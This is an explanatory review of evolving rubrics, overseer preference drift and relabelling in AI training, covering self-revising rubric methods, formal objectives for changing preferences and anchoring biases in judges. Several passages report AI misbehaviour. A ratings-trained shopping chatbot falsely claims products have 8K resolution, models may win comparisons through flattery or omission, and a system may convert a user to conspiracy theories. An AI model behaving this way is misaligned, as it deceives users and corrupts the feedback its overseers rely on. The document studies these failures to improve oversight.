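The generator that trained without human rubrics became much better at judging safety, and the researchers conclude that its criteria had drifted towards the safety concerns common in medical data. It scored low on the last two tests, but fixed human rubrics did about as badly there, so losing the human reference can't be the only cause. The team ran each experiment only once.

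### Replacing saturated criteria

RARE changes less of the rubric at a time. The policy writes eight video scripts for a request, and a criterion can be replaced only if all eight get full credit on it. GPT-5.4 then writes up to three replacements based on differences among the scripts. The judge scores the same scripts on the new criteria, and every other criterion keeps its score. In one example, all the scripts for a ghost story included the requested elements. The replacement criterion required the ending to explain the earlier clues. A script that revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure scored zero because that ending left the supernatural events unexplained.

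Replacements that penalised a fault worked better than those that rewarded a strength. They raised the average score by 3.82 points out of 100 over fixed rubrics written for each request. A simpler version, which periodically rewrites one rubric shared by all requests of a type, gained 1.08 points.

Tian and colleagues used a paired-branch test to isolate the effect of a single rewrite of the shared rubric. For each of three types of video, they made two copies of the policy just before the first rewrite and trained both for 20 more steps, one with the old rubric and the other with the new one, using the same data in the same order. The average advantage of the new rubric grew from 0.12 points after 5 steps to 0.79 after 20.

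GPT-5.4 judged both branches on twelve metrics, three each for meeting the request, coherence of the story, feasibility of filming and dramatic effect. The comparison is good evidence that these three rewrites helped, although the effect was small. But the metrics stayed the same throughout, so the test shows only that a changing rubric can help a policy reach an unchanging goal. A test of whether a rubric follows a changed goal would have to change the metrics partway through.

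Once RARE replaces a saturated criterion, the policy can neglect it without losing reward. To check for this, the team scored new scripts on the replaced criteria, and at the end of training 90.4% still got full credit. Some decline was likely even without neglect, because RARE picks criteria to replace at a moment when all eight scripts happen to pass. An overseer who cared about those criteria might still want to keep checking them.

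### Following the policy or the overseer

Suppose the overseer of the paper summaries starts to care about uncertainty while the policy stays the same. None of these systems would respond, because none receives anything new from the overseer. All of them can change their criteria when the policy changes, even if the overseer's goal stays the same.

| Method | What leads to new criteria | Human judgment in the training rubric |
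|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | Differences between the answers of two policies | People wrote the original criteria, which remain in use |
| DR Tulu | The policy's latest answers and search results | None |
| EvoRubrics | Each training step | The generator's reward depends partly on human-written rubrics |
| RARE | Full credit for all eight outputs | None; GPT-5.4 wrote the original rubrics |
| RACE | Too many groups with high, nearly equal scores | None |

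These systems may still find the overseer's new criterion by chance. Rezaei and colleagues list the handling of uncertainty among the themes of their generated criteria. A model that compares summaries may well detect hidden uncertainty if only some of them hide it, but if they all do, there is no difference to detect. Even if DR Tulu's rubric writer detected the fault, the system would drop the criterion because every answer would get the same score. These methods are therefore least likely to keep a new criterion when every output has the fault, which is when the overseer most needs one.

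RACE, the method Chen, Jiang and colleagues propose, can work against a change of goal. When varied answers get nearly equal scores, it saves the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. It later rewards the rubric writer for widening the gap between their scores and penalises it for reversing their order. In the earlier example with summaries A and B, adding weight for uncertainty put B ahead of A. RACE would penalise a rubric that did this, even though that rubric would be the correct one. If the two scores are exactly equal, a fixed rule decides which answer counts as better, so the reward depends on an arbitrary order.

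RACE averaged 73.0 across eight benchmarks of maths, code, reasoning and knowledge, compared with 71.3 for a fixed schedule of rubric updates. Correct answers on benchmarks like these don't depend on an overseer's changing preferences.

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rubric generator that receives more reward when its rubric favours the answer people preferred. This ties the criteria to human judgment, but the generator can go stale just as a reward model can.

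### Criteria that nobody asked for

A criterion has to separate outputs to be any use in training, but that doesn't mean anyone wants it. If a fraction $p$ of outputs meet a yes-or-no criterion, the standard deviation of the scores is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The standard deviation of pass/fail scores is highest when half the outputs pass, whatever the criterion is about. Suppose seven of eight summaries state uncertainty properly, and four of the eight avoid opening with "This paper". The standard deviations are 0.33 and 0.50. A system that keeps only the criterion with the highest standard deviation will keep the rule about openings and drop the one about uncertainty. The policy will then learn to vary its first words, and its rising score will look like progress even though the score no longer measures how well it states uncertainty.

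OnlineRubrics tries to prevent this by telling its model to look for differences that mark "genuinely helpful" answers, and EvoRubrics by using the human rubrics. These precautions probably help, but Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator may still drift towards narrow criteria, and that a policy and a rubric writer built from the same model may amplify each other's biases.

Most checks by people concern the outputs rather than the criteria. Tian and colleagues had five doctoral students compare 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method produced each script. The majority preferred RARE's script in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric's in 13, with no winner in the other nine. This supports the method overall, and is especially useful because GPT-5.4 both wrote the criteria and scored the main test. But it doesn't show which replacement criteria the students would have endorsed,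 and good criteria could have outweighed a few pointless ones.

A more direct check uses *RubricBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares model-generated rubrics with human standards. With rubrics from the smaller EvoRubrics generator, a judge picked the preferred answer 51.9% of the time, up from 48.9% before training. For the larger generator, the figure rose from 50.0% to 52.4%. Random guessing would score 50%, so these rubrics captured very little of what people preferred.

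RARE revised its rubrics 3,336 times in one set of training runs, so reading every revision would take a reviewer about 110 hours, even at two minutes each. An overseer could more easily check a random sample, or only the criteria that change the policy's rewards most.

### Starting from human verdicts

*GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives people a larger role. The system evaluates how human-like a chatbot's conversation is, and it hasn't yet been used for training. Three experts rated four responses to each of 50 conversations, which were chosen because all three agreed on every response. Language models drafted a rubric from these ratings and revised it wherever the judge's scores differed from the experts'. On the quality part of the rubric, agreement between the judge and the experts rose from 65.4% to 86.6% over ten rounds.

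The system then writes new conversations to test the rubric. It can clarify an existing criterion automatically, but it needs new human ratings before it adds a criterion or changes the boundaries between existing ones. These ratings can therefore update the rubric when the overseer's goal changes.

Even an automatic clarification can change what a criterion means. In one conversation, a user repeatedly told the chatbot to stop engaging. It replied that it understood and would quietly keep the user company. The experts gave this a middling score, but the judge gave it top marks. The system resolved the disagreement by changing its criterion for length from whether the content was relevant to whether the user had requested it. This brought the rubric closer to the experts' recorded view. If the experts had since changed their minds, the same process would have moved the rubric towards a view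 they no longer held.

Lin and colleagues also tested the rubric on 178 new conversations, using only the 51.1% of responses on which the experts agreed unanimously. GrowLoop matched the experts' choice between two responses, including ties, 78% of the time, compared with 58% for the next-best methods. This is much stronger evidence of agreement with people than the *RubricBench* results, though for a narrower task and only where the experts agreed. The team has tested just one full cycle, before any new human ratings came in, so it is not yet known how well the rubric would follow experts whose standards had changed.

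## The case for continuous relabelling

Neither a reward model nor a rubric that rewrites itself can reliably follow a change in the overseer's goal unless someone supplies new human judgments. The obvious policy is to keep supplying them. Whenever the criteria change, the overseer judges stored outputs again, and the team updates whatever it built on the old labels. The argument for doing so has three premises:

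1. The overseer's later judgments are better informed than the earlier ones.
2. Relabelling records the later judgments.
3. The new labels reach the evaluation set and the trained system.

If all three premises are true, relabelling improves the specification. Most people would accept the argument for the summaries that hide uncertainty, but each premise could be false.

### Why a system needs feedback after it acts

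A mathematical result explains why the judging must continue after the first round. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) study an assistant that keeps written notes on each user's preferences. If its notes say that Kate's favourite drink is Coke but she now prefers Sprite, the assistant will confidently bring her a Coke, and it has no reason to ask first.

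In one model, the assistant does $T$ tasks, each with one right action, and the user's preferences switch at most $K$ times. If the assistant never uses feedback after acting, its number of mistakes grows in proportion to $T$. If it starts with the right preference and updates after its first mistake following each switch, it makes at most $K$ mistakes.

To prove the first part, they take two drinks and a single switch at a random time. The assistant gets the same request and sees the same drinks every time, so nothing reveals when the switch happens. At task $t$, serving the old favourite is wrong with probability $t/T$, and serving the new one is wrong with probability $(T-t)/T$. Even the best choice at every task leaves

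$$\text{expected mistakes} \ge \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\min(t,\,T-t)}{T} \approx \frac{T}{4}$$

Over 1,000 tasks, that is 250 mistakes, compared with one for the assistant that accepts a correction.

The second part assumes that feedback after a mistake reveals the right action, but real feedback is less reliable. If the user's feedback points to the wrong one of two drinks 15% of the time, an assistant that always obeys the latest feedback will be wrong on about 150 tasks in 1,000, even if the user's preferences never change. The assistant could wait for a second correction, but it would then adapt more slowly. Liang and colleagues list noisy feedback among the limitations of their method.

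The guarantee also weakens if preferences change often. If a user switches every five tasks, it allows up to 200 mistakes in 1,000 tasks. More fundamentally, the model defines the right action as whatever the user prefers at the time. The result shows that a system needs feedback to follow a changed preference, but it can't show that the new preference is better.

The team also tested assistants on simulated users and switched the users' preferences partway through. In one test, with 40 users at home and in the office, a user who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy might now want an energy drink. After a period of learning the new preferences, assistants that had been corrected after acting succeeded on about 68% of new requests. An assistant with no memory succeeded on 45%, and one that could only ask questions beforehand succeeded on 36%, because its old notes had made it confident and it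 had stopped asking. In an online shopping test, the success rates were 67% with corrections after acting, 56% with questions beforehand and 27% with no memory.

A team could make the same mistake by consulting the overseer only about outputs its checker scores with low confidence. It would then not ask about outputs the checker accepts with high confidence, even if the overseer has changed their mind about them.

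### Three sources of a later verdict

The first premise is true when the overseer has learned something relevant. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), simulated shoppers asked a chatbot which of three products to buy. The chatbot could see all the products' features, but the shoppers had to rely on what it told them. Training the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation raised the shoppers' satisfaction but reduced the real value of their purchases to below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted.

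When the shoppers learned how the purchase had turned out before giving a rating, satisfaction and real value both rose. The outcome didn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so overselling could do little to raise its ratings. The shoppers judged better because they had new information, and a delay alone would not have helped. A shopper who rates the conversation a week later, but before the television arrives, still doesn't know how the purchase turned out. Likewise, an overseer who rereads a summary a month later without the paper is no better informed, though the verdict may change.

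A later verdict can also differ because the overseer has adapted to what is available. Two participants in Shankar and colleagues' study relaxed a rule from "all" to "most" after seeing how often the model broke it. Carroll and colleagues discuss Jon Elster's work on *adaptive preferences*, which change without the person intending it. Elster's book *Sour Grapes* is named after the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. Lowering a standard to match the model may be sensible when deciding what to release this month, but it removes a reason to improve the model.

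The third source is influence by the system being judged. Training on human comparisons rewards the response that wins, and Carroll and colleagues warn that a model may learn to win through flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving things out. The effect can outlast a single response. If a model states every tentative finding as settled, an overseer new to the subject may wrongly come to believe that the findings are settled and stop objecting.

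A team can partly distinguish whether an overseer's verdict changed through learning, adaptation or influence by asking for a second verdict from a colleague who knows the subject but hasn't read the model's earlier summaries. If the colleague reads the paper and reaches the same new verdict, the overseer has probably learned something. If only people who have read hundreds of the model's summaries agree with the overseer, adaptation or influence is more likely.

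### Which moment's preferences should count?

Even a perfect record of how someone's preferences changed would not settle which ones to follow. Carroll and colleagues show this with a formal model. Instead of one fixed reward function, their model has a family of them, $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change $\theta$, so someone has to decide which $\theta$ to use in the total

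$$\sum_t R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$ and $a_t$ is what the system does.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one +100. Before seeing any, he would want the system never to show them, but afterwards he would want it always to show them. Adding up the ratings as he gives them favours converting him if the system can show him at least three theories.

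The same mathematics describes a personal trainer that nudges a tired client, who becomes energetic and welcomes more nudges. Many people would object to the first case but not this one, so the formula isn't enough to choose between the earlier and later preferences. Someone has to judge what kind of influence is acceptable.

The paper compares eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it permits or prevents |
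|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Permits changing the person if later satisfaction outweighs the initial objection |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Permits any influence that leaves the person satisfied at the end |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can prevent legitimate changes of mind, or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives no credit for improvements the system brings about |
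| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Permits clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Depends on who chooses, and how well |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Permits only what all of them find at least as good as inaction, which may be nothing else |

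The initial-reward objective can fail even when the first preference is sincere. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he will hate it once he starts.

A team faces a similar choice about old labels. Keeping the first day's labels forever resembles initial reward, leaving each label as the overseer gave it resembles real-time reward, and relabelling everything under the latest criteria resembles final reward. Continuous relabelling therefore shares final reward's weakness, because it accepts any change the later overseer is happy with, however the change came about.

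Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious, even with complete knowledge of the person's reward functions and how they change. Collecting more labels would therefore not remove the problem. They are less worried about changes of belief. If someone's verdict has changed only because they learned a fact, it seems strange to say that their reward function has changed. A designer could score everything by what the person would say with correct beliefs. This supports relabelling the summaries that hide uncertainty, since the overseer always wanted readers to understand the papers.

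### Why a considered revision might deserve authority

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that this kind of caution goes too far. ParetoUD rejects any policy that even one version of the person would rate below inaction, so they expect that in practice it would often recommend doing nothing. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and propose limiting it. One of their conditions, *reflective endorsement*, gives authority to the person's later view. At the end of a period, the person should not wish that things had gone another way that was readily available.

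On its own, this condition has the same weakness as final reward, since Bob the believer would endorse his own conversion. Kanwal and Tran therefore add others. The system must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate, and it may shift their preferences only so far from where they would otherwise have gone:

$$\sum_t d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B$$

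Here $\pi$ is the system's policy, $\pi_0$ is a baseline, $d$ measures the distance between two sets of preferences, and $B$ is the total influence allowed. A second limit applies to the change at any single step. For the paper summaries, the baseline could be a colleague who reads the same papers without the summaries.

These conditions would rule out Bob's conversion if the theories are false or $B$ is small. But Kanwal and Tran leave $B$, the distance and the baseline for others to choose, and they haven't tested the scheme. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

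Philosophers who write about nudging offer a simpler test. As Carroll and colleagues recount, Paul and Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by their own judgment afterwards. Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated that judgment, and requires the person to approve both before and after. An overseer can apply this by asking whether they would have accepted the new criterion on the first day if someone had pointed out the fault. The requirement to state uncertainty would probably pass, but the rule against opening with "This paper" probably would not. The test catches manipulation well, but it can also reject a criterion that the overseer needed experience to appreciate.

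Some evidence suggests that reflection improves people's reports about themselves. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) cites consumer research in which people who reflected on their preferences reported them more accurately, and medical research in which reflection improved diagnoses. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites studies in which prompts to consider trade-offs led to more stable statements of preference. The medical evidence is the least relevant here, because a diagnosis has a right answer that doesn't depend on the doctor. Stability is only weak evidence of better judgment.

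Taking longer over a choice isn't enough to make people consistent either. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people who took more time over repeated choices were slightly less consistent, even after the researchers allowed for how hard the choices were. Slow answers may reflect distraction as well as thought. The researchers suggest showing people where they contradicted themselves. A relabelling session could do the same by showing the overseer both verdicts on a summary and asking which should stand, and why.

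The overseer's reason for a new verdict matters because a preference alone doesn't give a verdict authority. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as normatively basic, that is, as needing no further justification. On that view, the new verdict should replace the old one if the reason for it is good.

### Relabelling part of a set

The second premise is that relabelling records the later judgments. Overseers rarely have time to relabel everything, so relabelling usually records only some of those judgments.

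Suppose a team has 1,000 stored verdicts on summaries, and a new criterion makes 120 of them stale. The overseer has time to relabel 200. If the team picks those 200 at random, about 12% of them will be stale, so the overseer will correct about 24 stale verdicts and leave about 96.

But the new criterion can change only some verdicts. A summary that already failed will still fail, and a summary of a paper with settled results can't hide uncertainty. Suppose this leaves 250 accepted summaries of papers with tentative results, including all 120 stale ones. Relabelling 200 of these will fix about 96 and leave 24 stale. If the overseer chose summaries at random from the whole set, it would have to relabel about 800 to fix 96.

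Someone first has to find the 250 papers. If the overseer had already set doubtful cases aside during structured labelling, those groups would help. Otherwise, a keyword search or a language model could pick out papers with tentative results. Either could miss some, so a random sample of the rest is worth checking. If the overseer rereads 50 of the other 750 and changes none, around 40 of the 750 labels could still be stale, because a sample of 50 can miss a fault that affects one item in twenty.

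Hurried relabelling can also damage good labels. Suppose the original verdicts correctly recorded the old criteria, and the overseer now gets 15% of the rereadings wrong. The random pass would fix about 20 stale labels but spoil 26 good ones, leaving the set worse than before. The targeted pass would fix about 82 and spoil 16.

A partly relabelled set can also mislead a team about which system is better. The table shows the expected scores, assuming no overseer mistakes, of two automatic checkers, one that perfectly matches the old criteria and one that perfectly matches the current ones.

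| Relabelled | Stale labels left | Old-criteria checker | Current-criteria checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 100% | 88% |
| 200 at random | 96 | 97.6% | 90.4% |
| 200 of the 250 affected | 24 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| All 250 affected | 0 | 88% | 100% |

After the random pass, the outdated checker still scores seven points higher on the set, although the team may believe it has updated the labels. The ranking reverses only once the overseer has corrected more than 60 of the 120 outdated labels, which would take about 500 random relabels.

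The harm is greater if nobody marks which labels are new. After the random pass, the records contain 24 rejections and 96 acceptances for the same fault, as if the overseer objected to hidden uncertainty one time in five. A reward model trained on these records would learn that summaries that hide uncertainty are usually acceptable. A method that discounts labels by age would also wrongly discount the new verdicts if they kept their old dates.

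With version numbers, the team could score the checkers on the 200 random relabels alone. The outdated checker would get about 88% and the current one 100%, close to their scores on a fully updated set. The targeted relabels are more useful for repairing the set but less suitable for scoring checkers, because nearly half of them are reversals, so the outdated checker would get only 52%. Keeping the old verdicts also lets the team undo a change if the overseer later decides that a criterion was a whim.

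### Getting the new labels into use

The third premise is easiest to satisfy for the assistant with written notes. When Kate corrects this assistant, it rewrites the most similar note, and it reads its notes before choosing its next action. But it still has to recognise when a recorded correction applies, and the best version in the household test succeeded on only about 69% of new requests after the preferences changed.

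A reward model adds steps, because the team has to relabel outputs, retrain the reward model and then train the policy on it. If the system writes 100 summaries a day and the team retrains it every 30 days, a change of criteria will come on average about 15 days before the next retraining, so the system will write 1,500 summaries to the old standard. If a fifth of them hide uncertainty, that one change leads to 300 faulty summaries, whereas the proposition about the assistant would allow only one. Even retraining may not fix the problem, since the old comparisons can outweigh the new ones and an overoptimised policy may need a restart.

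Teams may also apply new labels in one place and forget another. If they update the evaluation set but not the reward model, the system will score badly and someone will probably look for the cause. If they retrain the system on the new labels but don't update the evaluation set, the improved system can score lower than the one it replaces, just as the checker with the current criteria scores 88% on the old labels while the outdated one scores 100%. A team that trusts its evaluation set would then reject the improved system.

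## How relabelling can entrench early framings

When overseers relabel, their new verdicts can stay close to the *early framing*, the first set of criteria and examples through which they described the goal. They remember their earlier grades, often have the old labels on screen, and judge outputs from a system that developers trained on those labels. Each round of continuous relabelling is meant to bring the labels closer to what the overseer would want on careful reflection, but a team could relabel every month and only refine the early framing.

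### Matching one's own earlier grades

One participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues tried to keep new grades consistent with earlier ones, but the larger experiments on this habit tested language models acting as judges. Those experiments are still relevant because many overseers leave routine grading to a language model.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested twelve models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use or a meal was healthy. Each test item came either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions, 90% of which had the same answer. The paper reports that the models moved towards the more common earlier answer by about five percentage points on average, and that five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty. The effect was about twice as large on items where the model had wavered in a new conversation. A relabelling session most needs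 to get borderline items like these right.

The direction of the effect needs checking, though. Under the paper's formula, a positive score means that a model followed the earlier answers, but the paper describes the average score of −0.054 as showing that models followed them. It treats negative scores the same way elsewhere, so the mistake is probably in the formula. The analysis also excluded the 7% of responses that couldn't be classified as yes or no. If all of these had contradicted the finding, the effect would have been about a seventh of its reported size.

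### An arbitrary start and orderly judgments afterwards

A person who grades consistently may still be relying on a mistaken first judgment. Psychologists call the influence of a number someone has just seen *anchoring*. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) recounts the best-known demonstration, by Tversky and Kahneman. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who had seen 10 said 25%, and those who had seen 65 said 45%.

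In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked business students whether they would buy items such as wine and a cordless keyboard for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay. Those with above-median numbers offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the item. Yet each student's prices were consistent with one another, and nearly all the students offered more for the better of two wines. Anyone who saw only one student's prices would have taken them for settled preferences.

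Replications have found weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found very little anchoring when they repeated the procedure with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to unpleasant sounds, and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The original study therefore probably overstates how much an obviously irrelevant number affects people. An overseer's first grade isn't obviously irrelevant, so it may anchor more strongly than a social security number does.

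The overseer grading the paper summaries might give the first one 7 out of 10 for no particular reason, then give a slightly better one 8 and a slightly worse one 6. The order is right, but the level is arbitrary, and so is any pass mark based on it. If the overseer grades the same summaries again next month and remembers the scale, the scores will match. High self-agreement during relabelling is therefore not evidence that the pass mark is in the right place. Comparative labels avoid this problem because they record only which summary is better.

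### Early examples and the threshold

The quality of the first examples can also affect later grades. In *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013) had people judge how relevant documents were to a search topic. One group started with highly relevant documents, another with moderately relevant ones, and a third with only non-relevant ones. All three then judged the same mixed set. The group that started with non-relevant documents gave the later ones higher scores, an effect the researchers call *threshold priming*.

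This is the kind of contrast effect that adaptation-level theory predicts. Someone loyal to a first impression would have kept giving low scores. Contrast can still keep a poor early framing in place for a while. If the first model writes terrible summaries, the overseer may be so relieved by the next model's accurate ones that they treat hidden uncertainty as a minor fault. But once good summaries become the usual comparison, the same effect should make the overseer stricter. Contrast moves the threshold up or down with recent experience, so it can't keep a set of criteria fixed by itself.

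Language models show a similar effect. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested four models that scored batches of documents for relevance from 0 to 3. Each batch began with four or eight documents that human assessors had scored either 0 or 3. The documents that came next were the same in both cases, and the assessors had scored them 2. On a question about the life cycle of a flea, GPT-4o gave these later documents an average of 1.74 after irrelevant ones and 0.88 after highly relevant ones. Three of the four models showed this contrast at every batch length. The fourth, LLaMA2-70B, showed it only in the shortest batches and slightly reversed it in the longest. These are old models, and the effect varied by topic, so its size in current judges is uncertain.

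A follow-up paper, *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether telling models to imitate someone with a particular personality would reduce the contrast. An agreeable personality reduced it in all eight test settings for two Llama models but in none for GPT-3.5. An emotionally stable one reduced it in six of eight settings for all three models. The study counted how often the contrast shrank, not by how much. It also didn't test whether the scores became more accurate, which less priming doesn't guarantee, since a judge that gave every document a 2 would show no priming.

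The contrast in these batches is the opposite of what Temkit reports. This may be because the models in the batch tests scored all the documents in a single reply, which encourages them to compare the documents. In Temkit's tests, each verdict was a separate turn in a conversation, which may have created a pattern for the model to continue. Neither experiment tested this explanation. If it is right, the direction of the bias depends on how a team presents the outputs to the judge.

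### Visible labels and suggestions

Relabelling tools often display the old label next to the output. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how this affects a judge model, using 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these when it judged them without seeing the old labels, but only 25 when the instructions included the wrong label. Telling it that the item was a revision, without giving the label, made almost no difference.

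Earlier scores had a similar effect. The team asked eight models to score answers of fairly good quality, each shown with a made-up earlier score that was always below the pass mark. Seven of the eight scored the same answers lower than they did without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's fell by 14.

In the earlier example of 1,000 stored verdicts, the overseer relabelled 200 of the 250 that a new criterion could affect, and corrected 96 of the 120 stale ones. If seeing the old verdicts halved the number of corrections, as it roughly did for GPT-4.1, only 48 would be fixed and 72 would stay stale. A checker that follows the old criteria would then score 95.2% on the set and one that follows the current criteria 92.8%, so the team would still choose the outdated checker after relabelling the same 200 verdicts.

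People also follow suggested labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 annotators label quotations from community conversations, most of them about health and vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Without help, the annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested for the New York quotations. When they could see the suggestions, they chose 81–87%, and they felt more confident but worked no faster.

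The suggestions also changed GPT-4's evaluation score. The researchers used F1, which is 1 when a system finds every correct label and adds no wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. If a team relabels its evaluation set with help from the model under test, the score can rise even though the model hasn't improved. Annotators also applied the label for people who based vaccine decisions on data to 19 quotations when they saw suggestions, compared with 4 when they worked alone.

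Some of the suggestions may have been right. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how well models infer facts about a speaker, a model found cases that human annotators had missed, such as a diner who complains that a dish doesn't look vegetarian. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key, so they can't tell how much of the extra agreement was improvement. People who see the same suggestion tend to make the same mistakes, so collecting more labels from them doesn't average those mistakes out.

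Accepting a suggestion is also less work than correcting it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong accepted wrong suggestions more often than those who didn't. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A relabelling form that asks for a reason only when the overseer changes a verdict would create the same incentive to keep the old one, so it would be better to ask for a reason either way.

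These effects can build up over several rounds. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) found that people became more biased after working with AI systems that had learned a bias from human judgments. The effect was larger than when people interacted with other people. If their new judgments train the next system, a slight bias in the first labels can grow without anyone intending it.

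### When the outputs lose their variety

An overseer could avoid every bias described so far and still get stuck. Suppose the overseer's criteria are a number that starts at 0 and would settle at 10 after the overseer had considered every kind of output. In each round, developers train the system on the current criteria, so its outputs centre on that number and spread a distance $s$ to either side. The overseer recognises the best output in the batch, moves the criteria to match it, and honestly relabels everything.

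If $s$ is always 1, the criteria move up by 1 each round and reach 10 after ten rounds. But training may also make the outputs more alike. If the spread halves each round, the total movement after $n$ rounds is

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1} = 2 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1}$$

This never exceeds 2, however many rounds the team runs. The last column of the table shows what happens if the team restores the original spread after every third round.

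| Round | Constant spread | Spread halves | Spread halves, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.94 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.998 | 6.25 |
| 17 | 10 | Just under 2 | 10 |

Relabelling stored outputs wouldn't help, because none of them is better than the best one the overseer has already seen. To the team, the specification would seem to have converged on the goal, because the criteria would change less each round and the overseer would be happier with the outputs.

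Halving is an arbitrary choice. If each round keeps a fraction $\rho$ of the previous spread, total movement can't exceed $1/(1-\rho)$, so the criteria reach 10 only if more than 90% of the spread survives each round. Reinforcement learning can reduce variety much faster. In the earlier example of pooled comparisons, the policy ended up omitting how certain the findings were from 99.8% of its summaries. An overseer who read 100 of them would have an 82% chance of seeing none that included it.

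The model also assumes that the overseer learns only from the system's outputs. A real overseer might read the original papers, hear complaints from users, or notice the direction of improvement and ask for something much further in that direction. The model therefore shows that lost variety is enough to entrench early framings even when the relabelling is honest, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

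Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, found something similar in a simulation of a shopping assistant. Their system selects sentences from product reviews and rewrites them as a summary for one user, who gives the summary a single score. The system estimates the user's interest $w_k$ in each of ten topics and updates it like this:

$$w_k^{\text{new}} \propto w_k\, e^{\eta f z_k}$$

Here $z_k$ is the share of the selected sentences about topic $k$, $f$ is how far the score was above or below the user's recent average, and $\eta$ sets the size of each update. If no sentence covers a topic, $z_k$ is zero and the score gives no specific information about that topic. A low score shifts weight away from the topics in the summary, but it spreads that weight over all the missing topics in proportion to their current estimates, so it can't identify which of them the user now wants.

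Partway through, Roy and colleagues switched the simulated user's interest to another topic. A version of the system that always chose the highest-scoring sentences recovered only weakly, while one that added some randomness to the choice recovered much better. The researchers attribute the difference to "early evidence-selection lock-in".

In PREFER, the researchers fixed the user's preferences in advance, so the system gets stuck rather than the overseer, who gets stuck in the shrinking-spread model. In both cases, no one can learn the value of an option that never appears. The benefit of randomness depended on the setup. In a separate test with ten topics, learning from feedback improved the match between the summaries and the user's interests by 0.297 for the random version and only 0.001 for the non-random version. With 15, 20 or 25 topics, the two versions improved about equally, so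 the lock-in may partly reflect how the researchers divided up the topics.

### Countermeasures

The best direct evidence is for hiding the old labels, because the experiments on visible labels compared judgments with and without them. Warnings are less reliable. In the tests by Kapetanovic and colleagues, telling GPT-4.1 to ignore earlier labels removed the average loss of accuracy on the marketing messages. A similar warning did not reduce the effect of old scores on a summary, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made that effect worse.

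A label can be hidden at first and still be used later. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* saw the model's answer only after recording their own. An overseer could likewise regrade a summary without seeing the earlier verdict, then compare the two. This works less well if the overseer remembers the earlier verdict, so it helps to wait a few weeks and mix the old summaries with new ones.

For judge models, Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for each item, which removes all influence from earlier verdicts. Mixing items that deserve a yes with items that deserve a no is a weaker fix, because even a balanced history pushed the models towards "no". If cost forces a team to use batches, it can have the model judge each item several times among different neighbours and average the results. In their 2024 test, Chen and colleagues recommend repeated trials in random orders. *Contextual Relevance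 and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* goes further and defines a document's relevance as an average over the sets and orders in which it might appear.

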